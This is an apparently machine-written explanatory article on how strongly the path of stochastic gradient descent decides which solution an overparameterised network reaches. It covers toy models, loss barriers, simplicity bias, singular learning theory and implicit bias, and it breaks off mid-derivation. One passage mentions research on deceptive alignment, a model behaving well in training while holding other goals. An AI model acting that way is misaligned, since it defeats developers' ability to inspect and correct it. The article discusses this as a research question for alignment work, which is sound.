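# How much the path of stochastic gradient descent determines the solution an overparameterised network reaches

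## What it means for the path to decide the solution

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. It starts with random values for the network's adjustable numbers, improves them in many small steps, and ends at one of a vast range of settings that would fit the training data equally well. Researchers disagree about how much that end point depends on the path, as opposed to the data and the design of the network. The answer bears on whether two training runs produce the same model, whether a change made early in training lasts, and why networks with so many adjustable numbers work on new data.

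Those adjustable numbers are the network's weights. An input passes through a series of layers made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by weights, adds them up, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The values in the layers between input and output are the network's internal representations of that input. The training loss is a single number for how badly the outputs miss their targets on the training examples. Plotted over all possible weight settings, it forms a surface, the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill on that surface. One step of SGD is

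w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

where w(t) is the list of all weights after t steps and η is the learning rate, or step size. The term g(t) is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, computed on a minibatch: a small random sample of the training examples. Since each minibatch gives a slightly different gradient, g(t) is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. A random seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the minibatches. Large models mostly train with relatives of SGD such as AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and people often say "SGD" loosely for the whole family.

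The solution is the network at the end of a training run. Path dependence is how much the solution changes when the initial weights, the data order or an early intervention changes, while the task and architecture stay the same.

### Why there are so many solutions

An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Each training example imposes one equation on the weights, that the output must equal the target, so n weights and d examples leave about n − d directions of freedom. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that, for networks with smooth activation functions, the weight settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. This surface could be empty, but the paper rules that out for a class of networks whose last hidden layer has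 at least d neurons. If the network has several outputs, each example imposes one equation per output. A network with a million weights, ten outputs and 50,000 examples would still have a 500,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes the shape of the landscape near a zero-loss point. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends along different directions. Cooper shows that, under a mild condition on the data, the Hessian at a zero-loss point has d positive eigenvalues and n − d that equal zero, so the loss curves upward in a few directions and is flat in all the others. The curvature, or sharpness, of a solution is how steeply the loss rises around it. Researchers usually measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or by the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

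Some of the freedom is trivial, because reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with the weights attached to them, changes the list of weights but not the function. This is called permutation symmetry, and a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. In a network just large enough for its task, these reorderings produce separate, equivalent minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join them into a single connected zero-loss surface.

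If the perfect fits all hang together, it may seem odd to speak of different regions at all. The usual answer is to ask about straight lines instead of winding routes. The loss barrier between two trained networks w and w′ is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between them, above the interpolated losses of the endpoints:

barrier(w, w′) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αw + (1−α)w′) − αL(w) − (1−α)L(w′) ]

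Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero. A basin is a low-loss region within which straight lines between solutions stay at low loss. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) notes that a clear barrier places two networks in different convex basins, but that a zero barrier proves they share a basin only under extra assumptions. The paper uses straight lines partly because curved low-loss paths may connect most or all minima, in which case they would rarely distinguish two runs. Straight lines are also useful in practice, because averaging the weights of two models works only if the loss stays low between them.

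Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with the target f(1) = 1 and half the squared error as the loss. One perfect fit uses only neuron 1 (a₁ = b₁ = 1, the rest zero), and another is the same network with the neurons swapped. Halfway between them, every weight is 0.5, the output is 0.5 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.125.

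### An example with two weights

The smallest network that shows the whole problem has one hidden neuron and two weights. The weight a multiplies the input, b multiplies the result, and so f(x) = abx. Give it one training example, x = 1 with target 1. The loss is

L = (ab − 1)²/2

and every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 fits perfectly. With a single example there is no minibatch noise. To take step size out of the picture as well, let the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights slide continuously downhill. This limit is called gradient flow, and here it reads

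da/dt = (1 − ab)b  and  db/dt = (1 − ab)a.

The quantity a² − b² stays constant throughout training, because its rate of change is 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt) = 2(1 − ab)ab − 2(1 − ab)ab = 0. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, call this difference the imbalance and prove a matrix version of the same law for linear networks with one hidden layer. Each run moves along one curve of constant a² − b² and stops where that curve meets ab = 1. The starting values of a and b determine the curve, and therefore the end point.

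The end point follows without any simulation. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give the formula. Writing D for the starting value of a² − b², a run that reaches ab = 1 ends with a² + b² = √(D² + 4). Adding and subtracting D then yields a² and b² separately. Two starts give:

| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) | a² + b² at the end | Hidden value for x = 1 | Output for x = 1 |
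|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 | 2.06 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The sum a² + b² is also the curvature of the loss across the hyperbola ab = 1. On the hyperbola, the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it. The run from (2, 0) therefore ends at a point more than twice as sharp as the one reached from (0.1, 0). If someone adds a little random noise to both weights after training, the expected loss rises by more than twice as much at the sharper point.

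The two runs also train at different speeds. Min and colleagues show that the loss shrinks at a relative rate of 2(a² + b²), which is 8 at the start (2, 0) and 0.02 at the start (0.1, 0). The run with the larger start trains faster and reaches a sharper solution.

Most researchers would probably say the two end points are in the same basin, because the loss on the straight line between them peaks at about 0.009, compared with 0.5 at the start (2, 0). The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also compute the same function, but the straight line between them passes through the origin, where the loss is 0.5.

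All of this holds for gradient flow, but finite steps break the conservation law, as Hofmann (2026) shows for the same pair of weights in *The Map Behind the Flow*.

### Weights, predictions and representations

In this example, the path changed the final weights and the curvature but not the predictions. Both runs end with f(x) = x for every input, not only the one in the training set. The hidden value differs, 2.06 against 1.00, but with one neuron that is only a difference of scale, which many measures of similarity between representations are designed to ignore.

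A claim of path dependence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the path affects the weights, the hidden values or the predictions. Two networks with different predictions or hidden values for the same input must have different weights, but different weights do not imply different predictions or hidden values. Because of permutation symmetry, reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights without changing its predictions, so a difference in weights is very weak evidence of a difference in predictions.

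Predictions can also depend on the starting weights when the training data don't fully determine the function. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which has no hidden layer, fits a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 1 whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Both weights always receive the same gradient, so training doesn't change w₁ − w₂. A run that starts from weights (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both solutions have zero training loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1.5.

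Min and colleagues find the same thing in linear networks with a hidden layer, where gradient flow never changes the part of the first-layer weights that acts on input directions absent from the training data. They also identify a set of starts from which gradient flow, when it converges, always reaches the smallest linear map that fits the data. This is an implicit bias, a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training algorithm and not from a penalty in the loss. Implicit bias can therefore coexist with dependence on the start. The algorithm has a preference within a family of starts, but outside that family the predictions depend on where training began.

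Networks that make the same predictions can have hidden representations that differ by much more than scale. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every zero-error solution of a two-layer linear network and the hidden representations each one allows. They compared representations using a matrix of similarities between the hidden values of each pair of inputs, and found that nearly any pattern of similarities is possible across the full set of solutions. In one demonstration, they chose weights that perfectly solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy, while the items' hidden values traced the outline of an elephant. Among solutions with the smallest possible weights, however, the training data alone determine the similarity matrix.

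In the two-weight model, (1, 1) is one of these smallest solutions, and the run from (0.1, 0) ends very close to it. Starting from small weights may therefore make representations agree across runs, even where the full set of solutions allows them to differ. Odd solutions such as the elephant exist, but we should not expect SGD to reach that one. Braun and colleagues leave open how often training reaches odd solutions, since their analysis covers all existing solutions, however they are reached.

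### Three claims under one name

The phrase "path dependence" is ambiguous in a second way, apart from the level. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post for people who work on AI safety, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training, and split it into eight properties. These include how much runs vary, whether the outcomes fall into a few distinct clusters, whether circuits (parts of the network that perform a particular computation) survive from early training to the end, and how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one. They suspect that the properties rise and fall together, but say they have no proof.

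Three of the claims matter most here, and people often argue about one while citing evidence for another:

- **Variance across seeds.** Ordinary runs that differ only in their random seed end in different solutions.
- **Sensitivity to early intervention.** Someone who deliberately changes the early part of training can change the final solution.
- **No closed form.** To say which solution training will reach, one has to follow it stage by stage. Inspecting the candidate solutions and picking, say, the simplest does not work.

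In the two-weight model, the claim about seeds can be false while the claim about intervention is true. Suppose every run draws a and b at random with a typical size of 0.01. Nearly every run ends very close to (1, 1) or its mirror image (−1, −1), with a curvature that equals 2 to several decimal places. An experimenter who compared a thousand seeds would report that the start has no effect on curvature. But if someone adds 2 to the weight a before the first step, the run ends near (2.06, 0.49) with a curvature of about 4.47, and under gradient flow no amount of further training undoes the change. A random draw would have to be about 200 standard deviations from the mean to have the same effect.

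A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post made this argument with numbers. Training might carry all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts to the same outcome, and a simple intervention could still reach the exception, since picking one case out of 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of selection. The commenter gave the example of a small network in which a penalty on the weights had a lasting effect even though it was active for only the first 100 or so steps. The reply was that this is probably right but should not be called path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the runs that ordinary training produces. The two agree about the mechanics but disagree about which variations count, so a claim of path dependence should state which variations it covers as well as its level.

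Whether the end point has a closed form is a separate question from whether a nudge changes it. In the two-weight model, a nudge changes the outcome, yet the formula for a² + b² gives the end point directly from the starting imbalance. The opposite can also happen. Suppose every run learns feature A before feature B, and A, once learned, removes the gradient that would have built B. Every seed then gives the same result, but a comparison of the finished solutions by size or simplicity could easily favour B, and only the order of learning explains why the network ends up with A.

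Path dependence is also easier to prove than to rule out. Two runs that behave differently are enough to show that a training process is path dependent at the level of predictions. Another commenter noted that ruling it out would require showing that two models agree on practically all inputs, which a finite test set cannot do. The same commenter expected some training processes to be highly path dependent and others not. That seems safer than assuming one answer for all of machine learning, and if it is right, developers could choose how path dependent their training is.

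Hebbar and Hubinger care how path-dependent training is because of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Suppose a developer can check a model's goals only while the model is still fairly simple. If path dependence is high, a good result halfway through training probably still holds for the finished model, and correcting a bad one early may work. If it is low, later training may replace whatever the developer inspected. But low path dependence would let researchers reason from priors about which solutions are favoured in general, such as those with the smallest circuits, without studying the details of training. Laboratories with slightly different procedures would also get similar models. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats the two cases separately when estimating the chance that a model will behave well in training while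 holding other goals. Hebbar and Hubinger's post takes no firm position on which case is real.

There are three competing views of what determines which solution SGD reaches. On the landscape view, some kinds of solution fill far more of the low-loss space than others, and SGD ends in these larger regions almost regardless of its path. On the history view, the initialisation and early steps commit a run to one basin, and later training only refines the solution within that basin. On the noise view, the step size and the randomness of the minibatches keep moving the weights through the set of zero-loss solutions, towards some and away from others, long after the network fits its data.

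## The view that the loss landscape decides: larger regions win

The procedure called Guess and Check draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. It would take far too long on most real tasks, but it follows no path, so how often it finds each function depends only on how much of weight space that function fills. The landscape view holds that SGD arrives at each function about as often as Guess and Check would. If that is right, the architecture and the data explain most of what a trained network does, and SGD's path matters less.

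This is a claim about predictions. It allows two runs to end at very different weights.

### Measuring the size of a function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, supplied much of the vocabulary. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting w to the function f_w that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. To say how many more, one has to choose a probability distribution over weights, usually a Gaussian like the one that supplies the starting weights for training. The prior of a function f is then

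P(f) = probability that f_w = f for a random draw of w.

"Volume" in this literature usually means this probability. Now bring in a training set S and discard every function that gets any example wrong. The functions that remain have the posterior probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the chance that a single random draw fits all of S. The B stands for Bayesian, since this is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest. Dividing by P(S) rescales all the surviving functions equally, so the data eliminate functions without changing the relative odds of those that survive. P_B(f|S) is also the frequency with which Guess and Check would return f.

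P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a training run from a random start ends at f. The landscape view says that P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S).

The definitions don't guarantee that P_SGD matches P_B. P_B measures the weight settings that compute f, while P_SGD measures the starting points from which training reaches f, and a function could in principle fill a large region that training seldom enters. The argument for expecting a match is that the volumes of these regions differ by many orders of magnitude. If one region is 10²⁰ times larger than another, training would need an enormous bias toward the smaller one to cancel the difference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compare this with evolution in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Simulations of RNA evolution tend to first find the shapes that the most genetic sequences produce, even though the search is very different from random sampling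 and never reaches equilibrium.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how unequal the volumes are in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

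Over ten billion draws, the counts closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). Under that law, the most common function would turn up about once in 89 draws, and the rarest would be some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. If every function had the same volume, the ten billion draws would almost certainly all produce different functions.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm can shorten their list of 128 outputs a great deal. This is called simplicity bias. It agrees with a general result from algorithmic information theory, which says that for many input-output maps

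P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The inequality only puts a ceiling on complex functions. It would also hold for a map with no bias at all, so the evidence that neural networks have the bias is experimental.

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. The same small network generalised badly when the target was a complex, random-looking function.

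### From volume to a bound on errors

The true function's prior probability also limits how many mistakes to expect after training. Call this probability p. Guess and Check would draw the true function after about 1/p tries, so it needs at most about that many to find a function that fits the training data. A function that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits m independent training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about e^(−εm). Among 1/p draws, we should therefore expect about e^(−εm)/p functions that fit despite such errors. That number falls below one when ε exceeds ln(1/p)/m, so the function Guess and Check returns probably has an error rate not much above this value.

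Valle Pérez and colleagues use a precise version, from a family of results called PAC-Bayes theorems. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the average error ε of functions drawn from the posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The true function always fits the data, so P(S) is at least p, and ln(1/p) can replace ln(1/P(S)). With p = 10⁻³⁰, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is below about 0.8%. The formula does not depend on the number of weights, so the landscape view also applies to overparameterised networks.

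On real data the bound is looser. For a convolutional network (a design for images that applies the same small filter at every position) trained to sort 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two classes, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%, where coin flips would give an error of 50%. The MNIST bound implies that a random network labels all 10,000 digits correctly with a probability of very roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, compared with 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ for coin flips.

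The theorem is about Guess and Check, so to apply it to SGD, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region close to uniformly. They tested this assumption directly only on the seven-input network, where they used two variants of SGD because plain SGD failed to reach zero error. The agreement was close, with some scatter.

### A million runs on handwritten digits

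Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption on larger networks. To make functions countable, they treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 fixed test images. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. Since each test image has two possible labels, 2¹⁰⁰ functions, about 10³⁰, fit the training data perfectly.

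To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from random starts, stopped each run after the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

Mingard and colleagues could not feasibly estimate P_B by Guess and Check, so they approximated it with a neural network Gaussian process. As the hidden layers of a randomly drawn network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances can be computed from the architecture. With squared-error loss, the distribution of test outputs given the training labels has an exact formula. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this distribution and converted the outputs to labels.

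The two sets of frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten, on a scale where the average function has probability 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

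The pattern held for four other optimisers, and in these further settings:

- convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST)
- an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, on film reviews
- a small fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere

Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each patch of an image, made the best function more likely under both random sampling and training. The two distributions also agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

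This is impressive, but it is less than a match across 10³⁰ functions. An average run got fewer than two of the 100 test images wrong, so a "function" here is mostly a short list of misclassified images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were close to independent, and that multiplying the error rates for single images predicted the joint probabilities well. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from about a hundred numbers, the error rates for individual images, which are similar under SGD and random sampling. Testing whether the two methods also produce similar correlations between errors would take a larger test set, but doubling its size means roughly squaring the number of runs.

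### What "almost" concedes

The paper's claim holds only approximately, and some of the exceptions are large. With Adam (the forerunner of AdamW) and cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13% for minibatches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Making the steps four times larger reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches generalised better. P_B does not depend on any of these training choices.

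Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. They separate why overparameterised networks generalise at all, which they think the prior explains, from how to improve a network that already works. This distinction is fair if the aim is to explain generalisation, but the difference between 1.13% and 2.67% is not obviously minor to someone who wants to know which solution a run will reach.

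Noisy labels reduced the agreement more. When the experimenters randomised 20% of the training labels, the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that random sampling never found. Mingard and colleagues argue that corrupted data make the posterior much less lopsided, so volume no longer outweighs everything else that affects training. This explanation fits the argument for the view, but it also means that the view should be weakest on tasks where many functions have comparable volume.

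Another worry is that the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network. Valle Pérez and colleagues had compared it with untrained networks 784 neurons wide, with randomly drawn weights, and found very good agreement, though only for the labels of ten images. Mingard and colleagues mention earlier work in which direct estimates of the posterior for finite networks differed more from SGD. More fundamentally, this Gaussian process has fixed covariances, so it can't adapt its internal features to the data, whereas trained networks often do. If SGD matches it on MNIST, that may be because MNIST needs little feature learning. A proper test would sample the weights of finite networks, and the later Guess and Check experiments and density-of-states measurements were attempts to do this.

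Even perfect agreement would not show that a run's solution is independent of its path. Suppose the two starting weights in the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are drawn independently from the same Gaussian, and the only training example is (1, 1) with target 1. The difference D = w₁ − w₂ is independent of the sum w₁ + w₂. Guess and Check keeps only draws with a sum of 1, which leaves the distribution of D unchanged. Gradient descent moves the sum to 1 without changing D, so both procedures produce the same distribution of solutions. Yet the prediction for the new input (1, 0) is (1 + D)/2, so each gradient descent run's starting weights determine its prediction. Mingard and colleagues cite a general proof that, for linear regression, gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights yields exact samples from the posterior.

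P_SGD is an average over initialisations, so the landscape view is compatible with considerable variance across seeds, and it predicts how much there should be. It does not cover deliberate interventions early in training. It implies that one can forecast how often each outcome occurs without following training stage by stage.

### Turning the simplicity bias down

If simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, weakening the bias should make them generalise worse. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias by changing the standard deviation σ of the random weights in networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve. When σ is large, these networks enter a "chaotic regime", in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Randomly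 drawn weights then produce complex functions much more often.

The test again used seven binary inputs, and a ten-layer network trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations and predicted the rest. The network did well on simple targets with σ = 1 and significantly worse with σ = 8. On very complex targets it did badly with either value.

This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, while the prior probability of each function falls as K rises. At σ = 1 it falls like 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At σ = 8 the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that they dominate. A learner can therefore very strongly favour simple functions and still overfit.

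Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted the results of training without training any networks. They multiplied the prior for each complexity level by the chance that functions at that level fit m examples, which they estimated from the few most accurate functions. The predictions captured the main trends in a thousand training runs, for both values of σ and several targets and training set sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they could not compute the full prediction, larger σ again led to more errors.

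This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the prior and the outcome changed with it. But σ also sets the weights from which SGD starts. The networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 have the same architecture, the same data and the same loss at every weight setting, so they differ only in where on the landscape training begins. Someone who believes that starting points matter could cite the same experiment.

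A function's volume depends on a choice of distribution over weights as well as on the landscape, because weight space is unbounded and so, in general, is the set of perfect fits. For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the choice hardly matters. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried Gaussian and uniform distributions with several variances and got nearly the same P(f). This is probably partly because multiplying every weight of a ReLU network by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the output, at least if the network has no bias terms (constants added to each neuron's sum). For tanh networks, the choice matters a great deal. The careful version of the landscape view is therefore that SGD favours functions with a large volume under the distribution from which its starting weights are drawn.

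### Singular learning theory

Researchers in a separate tradition, singular learning theory, reach a similar view by studying how fast volume shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. The theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, extends Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings fit equally well.

The losses w² and w⁴, each in a single weight w, both have their minimum at zero, but w⁴ is flatter there. The loss w² is below 0.0001 from −0.01 to 0.01, a width of 0.02. The loss w⁴ is below 0.0001 from −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2, which is ten times as large. This ratio multiplies across independent weights, so the flatter region is 10¹⁰ times larger with ten weights and 10¹⁰⁰ times larger with a hundred. The ratio also grows as the loss threshold falls. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, it is 100 for each weight.

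As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of a minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A smaller λ means a broader minimum. Unlike the volume, λ doesn't depend on the distribution over weights, as long as that distribution is smooth and positive near the minimum. This partly answers the objection that the choice of measure is arbitrary, although the constant factors still matter with finite data.

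The learning coefficient affects the posterior through a quantity called the free energy. Let n now stand for the number of training examples and L for the average loss at a minimum. The posterior weights each setting w in proportion to e^(−nL(w)), times its prior density. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and the rest have a volume of about n^(−λ). The whole region around the minimum therefore has a total weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total:

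F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the posterior. The first term favours accuracy and the second favours breadth, and accuracy counts for more as data accumulate. Suppose region A has an average loss 0.01 lower than region B, but a learning coefficient λ that is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, A's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10 relative to B's, but its higher λ adds about 35, so B dominates. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the addition is about 46, so A dominates. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples. Among regions with equal loss, the one with the smallest λ always dominates eventually. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) explains that these most singular solutions also have the lowest Bayesian generalisation error in the limit of large samples.

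The learning coefficient λ differs from curvature. In the model f(x) = abx with target 1, the solutions (1, 1) and (2.06, 0.49) have curvatures of 2 and 4.47, but both have λ = 1/2. The strip of low loss is about 1.5 times wider at (1, 1), and this ratio does not change with the amount of data. If the target were 0, the perfect fits would form the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, where every entry of the Hessian is zero. Singular learning theory is named after singularities such as this crossing.

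All of this describes Bayesian inference. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), which introduced many machine learning researchers to the theory, listed "SGD vs the posterior" among its open problems. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the theory is useful, but still concedes that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones. A sceptical post, *My impression of singular learning theory*, accepts that SGD would favour broad basins in general, but finds no mechanism that would lead it to the special points where several broad basins meet.

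### Flat places that hold on to SGD

According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), for SGD to sample from a posterior, the minibatch noise would have to be equally strong in all directions and at all points of weight space. Real minibatch noise isn't like that, and *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines the consequences in landscapes with one or two weights.

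The models in the post have the form f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in the weights. The target is zero plus random noise, so the expected loss is Q(w)² up to constants. Choosing Q therefore makes it easy to build minima of any flatness. The experimenters ran SGD many times from random starts and compared the end points with the low-temperature posterior, meaning the posterior for a very large sample.

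In some landscapes, SGD agreed with the posterior. The one-weight loss (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ has a sharp minimum at −1.8 and a flatter one at 1.8. Of 10,000 runs, nearly all that fell into the sharp minimum jumped out within 500 steps and moved to the flatter one, as expected from the posterior. They escaped only when the step size was large enough.

SGD and the posterior disagreed when both minima were flat. With the loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, the posterior eventually concentrates entirely on w₀, the flatter of the two. SGD runs that started near −w₀ stayed there throughout the experiment. More runs ended at w₀, but only because more started in its wider basin.

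The two-weight experiments show the cause most clearly because there is no barrier to cross. In both landscapes below, every point on the line w₁ = 0 has zero expected loss, and the origin is the flattest point on that line.

| Expected loss | Noise on the line w₁ = 0 | Where SGD goes | Where the posterior concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | Pushes sideways, off the line | Slowly towards the origin | The origin |
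| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | None | Stays where it reached the line | The origin |

A minibatch gradient in these models is proportional to the gradient of Q. In the first landscape, Q slopes across the line, so each minibatch pushes the weights slightly off it. Away from the line, the loss slopes towards the origin, so the weights zigzag in that direction. In the second landscape, the gradient of Q is zero all along the line, so there is no noise there and the distance to the origin stays constant. More generally, the post shows that near a minimum of such models the covariance of the noise is proportional to the Hessian, so flat directions have no noise and SGD can't move along them.

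So flatness can count against the view that the landscape decides. Bayesian sampling favours a flat region because it is large, but SGD may stop in the first flat region it enters, which depends on where it starts.

The experimenters caution that a landscape with two weights is very different from that of a real network, where some directions nearly always remain steep. The toy results also concern which weights SGD reaches, whereas the MNIST experiments concern which functions it reaches. Every minimum in the toy models has Q(w) = 0 and so computes the same function, f(x) = 0. The runs that got stuck ended at different weights but made identical predictions, so they do not contradict a claim about how often SGD reaches each function.

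Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to keep the posterior while allowing for stickiness. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the geometry of the loss surface determines how easily the weights can move. They derive that, for reasonable step and batch sizes, SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior, one that weighs the data more or less strongly than Bayes' rule would, restricted to the places SGD can reach. In the later conference version, they add that such a steady state may not exist. If they are right, volume governs where SGD ends up within the region it can reach, but that region may still depend on the path.

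## The view that the training history decides

On the history view, where a network starts and what it learns first decide which of the many perfect fits to the training data it reaches, and these fits can differ in their predictions on new inputs. One can prove this for simple models. For practical networks, the evidence comes from experiments that change the early part of training and measure how much of the effect remains at the end.

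### Linear regression keeps part of its start

Linear regression predicts w·x, the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights. The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ was a small case, and the difference w₁ − w₂ that survived training there has a counterpart for larger datasets. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on an example with input x and target y is

(w·x − y) x,

which is always a multiple of x. A minibatch gradient averages such multiples, so every step of SGD adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. The set of all such combinations is the span of the data. Split the starting weights into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it. Training changes the first part and never the second.

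Any two perfect fits give the same output on every training input, so the difference between them is at right angles to the span. The data therefore determine the part of the solution inside the span, and the starting weights determine the rest. If the run reaches a perfect fit, step size, batch size and data order change the route but not the end point. Data order may matter more in deep networks. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) shows that using each example once per epoch, as most training does, changes SGD's average route compared with drawing every minibatch independently.

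A linear model with two weights has a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target 2. The weights that fit it perfectly form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and every gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of (1, 2). A run that starts at (0, 0) adds 0.4 × (1, 2) and ends at (0.4, 0.8). A run that starts at (1, 0) already outputs 1, so it adds only 0.2 × (1, 2) and ends at (1.2, 0.4). For the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 1.2.

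This may seem too easy, because the two runs began as different functions and still differ where the data had no influence. In the next model, all the runs begin as the same function.

### The same starting function, a different solution

A diagonal linear network replaces each weight wᵢ of linear regression with uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trains u and v instead. It can express the same functions as linear regression. If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, every wᵢ starts at zero, so the network initially outputs zero for every input, whatever α is. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues worked out how the solution that gradient flow reaches depends on α.

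With the single example above, gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

duᵢ/dt = 2(y − f) xᵢ uᵢ  and  dvᵢ/dt = −2(y − f) xᵢ vᵢ,

where f is the current output. Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Let s be four times the error y − f, accumulated over training. Then uᵢ = α exp(xᵢs/2) and vᵢ = α exp(−xᵢs/2). For x = (1, 2), this gives

w₁ = α²(eˢ − e⁻ˢ)  and  w₂ = α²(e²ˢ − e⁻²ˢ).

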